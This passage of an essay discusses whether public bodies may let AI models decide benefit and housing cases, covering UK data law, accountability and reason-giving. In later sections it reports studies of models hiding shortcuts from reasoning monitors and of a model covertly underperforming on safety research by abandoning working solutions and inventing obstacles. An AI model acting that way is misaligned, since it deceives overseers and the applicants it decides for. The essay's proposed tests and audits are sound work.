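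The stricter British rule applies to significant decisions based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data, according to Littler's *UK Key Provisions of Data Use and Access Act 2025*. If the woman who fled sends a hospital record of her injuries, the rule may therefore limit the council's use of its model more tightly than if she sends a letter from the refuge. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for regulations that define "meaningful" human involvement. Until then, it is unclear whether a caseworker with two minutes per file is meaningfully involved.

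The new British articles control how the council uses personal data. They do not give it the power to hand its decisions to a program, and they do not remove the rule in *British Oxygen*. A council could comply with every safeguard in the 2025 Act and still act unlawfully by refusing to consider exceptions.

### Being judged by someone with a stake in the matter

Legislatures could remove all these obstacles, so whether they should is not only a legal question. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that decision-makers in a democracy should be people who could face such decisions themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, which gives her a reason to take the verdict seriously and makes judging part of democratic self-government. A machine can never stand trial,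 however accurate it becomes.

The argument is persuasive for juries but weaker for most officials. An immigration judge who is a citizen will never face deportation from her own country, and a housing officer who owns her home may be very unlikely to need the grant. They might have been in the applicant's position if their lives had gone differently, but such a remote possibility does little to explain why the judge would take particular care. It may also matter more whether the people who made the rules could be subject to them. Even if a model that awards grants can't be subject to its own decisions, the councillors who adopted it could be.

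In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, the skilled processing of information, from judgement, which requires a commitment to the world the information is about. A caseworker with judgement knows that a claimant is not the same as the claimant's file, and cares if the file is wrong. Smith thinks computers, which have nothing at stake, can reckon extremely well without caring whether they have got the world right.

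Smith would therefore deny that a model could judge as well as a good official, even if it matched her results. His view suggests that a system that doesn't care about the world should do worst when its file is incomplete, and this is roughly what Afane and colleagues found when models decided unemployment claims without the necessary facts. But a checklist corrected much of that weakness without making the models care about anything. Officials can also stop caring, as Zacka observed, and we do not treat an indifferent caseworker's correct decision as invalid.

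A third argument is about unequal treatment. Under discretion, two people who have each lived at an address for four months may get different answers. The one who loses may find this easier to accept from a person who can explain the difference and risks her reputation if the explanation is bad. Research on procedure partly supports this. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyler (1990) found that Chicago residents' views of the police and courts depended heavily on whether they felt fairly treated, not just on whether they had won. But people may also accept an unjust decision from a charming official. San Francisco's asylum judges sign their decisions, but that does not make a gap of 88 percentage points acceptable.

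### Whether an agency can answer for its system

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and harm to others. He concludes that none justifies a general right. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would cover due process, privacy and discrimination as well as accuracy. On this view, the woman who fled is entitled to a correct answer and a fair process. If a model provides both, she has no further complaint, and a caseworker who makes more mistakes would only leave her worse off.

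Huq's proposal still needs somebody to answer for the machine, and the usual reply is that the agency can. Ministers answer to Parliament for thousands of decisions they have never seen. When a caseworker makes a mistake, the council normally pays, and most applicants never learn the caseworker's name. An agency has more money than a caseworker, lasts longer and is easier to sue.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only the person who made a decision can answer for it. But whoever answers for a decision must also be able to find out why it was made and to put it right. Suppose a program decides 500,000 disability claims a year, gets 1% of them wrong, and only the head of the agency can substitute a new decision. At half an hour each, correcting the errors would take

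500,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2,500 hours

which is more than a full working year for one person, even if she never looked at a complaint that turned out to be unfounded. Brennan and colleagues warned of this bottleneck. Naming the head of the agency tells the applicant whom to hold responsible, but it does not give her someone with time to read her file. Robodebt had responsible ministers throughout, and the government still took more than four years to correct it.

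An agency that used a capable model could do better by giving trained staff the power to change the model's decisions, paying compensation automatically when an error was found, and requiring a senior official to report on patterns of error. Applicants might then get quicker and fuller answers than many councils give today. But the agency could still answer for a decision only as well as it understood why the model made it.

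### Reasons that leave something out

Anyone with a duty to give reasons for a decision must give the real ones. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, discusses a case in which an employer refused to bargain with a union. Officially, the US labour board required only a reasonable doubt that most workers still supported the union, but in practice it demanded proof that they did not. The Supreme Court held that an agency may not announce one standard and apply another. Bell argues that machine learning routinely does this, because it derives its own standard from correlations and applies it unannounced.

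Bell also doubts that correlations can explain a finding about a particular past event. The fact that somebody's screensaver is blue 90% of the time is a good basis for predicting its colour tomorrow, but a poor one for finding that it was blue at 9:33 last night if a witness was looking at the screen. Bell was writing about older systems. A language model can discuss the witness's account, or quote the letter from the refuge, and produce reasons that look like a good official's, but it is hard to know whether those reasons guided the decision.

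In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone could have been misled, because fewer open mentions did not mean fewer shortcuts. Google used this example to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had already reported an experiment that applied such a penalty deliberately, and found that a model could learn to hide its intent and go on cheating.

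A public office could easily repeat the mistake. Courts and auditors penalise bad reasons, as they should. If a supplier trained a housing model to avoid explanations that led to successful appeals, the model might stop mentioning that it had discounted handwritten letters but still discount them. It would be safer not to reward or penalise the model's working notes during training, and to compare them with the reasons it sends to applicants. The notes could still be incomplete, but training would not have given the model an incentive to hide things in them.

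In November 2026 OpenAI reported a different problem in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as AI capabilities research, but only about 10% on matched tasks framed as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse. Staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

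In casework, such a model could give reasons that were accurate but misleading. If it were biased against a strict residence condition, it might search hard for grounds to waive that condition. If it were biased against the waiver, it might write truthfully that it had found no evidence of violence, without mentioning that it had barely looked. An official who disagrees with a policy can do the same, as some Boston housing staff did when files went missing. OpenAI studied research tasks and did not find the exact cause, so the same gap may not appear in a benefits office. An office could test for it by giving the model matched files under policies it might be biased for or against, and comparing how many documents it opened.

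People are not very good at reporting their own reasoning either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A caseworker who refuses an applicant because of his manner may sincerely believe that his paperwork was the reason.

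A tribunal can question the caseworker, and she may lose her job if she lied. This discourages her from hiding her reasons but does little about reasons she doesn't know she had. That second problem is easier to investigate with a model, because a reviewer can change the file and rerun the case, whereas a caseworker would remember the file. Suppose a model refused the woman who fled and gave lack of evidence as the reason. A reviewer could add the refuge's letter to the file and run the case twenty times. If the model still refused her in eighteen of those runs, lack of evidence probably didn't decide the case.

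The test requires the same model, instructions and documents that produced the refusal. Suppliers regularly update models and withdraw old ones, and a tribunal may not hear the appeal for many months. Before a council lets a model decide anything, its contract should guarantee that reviewers can still run the version that made a decision until the applicant can no longer appeal.
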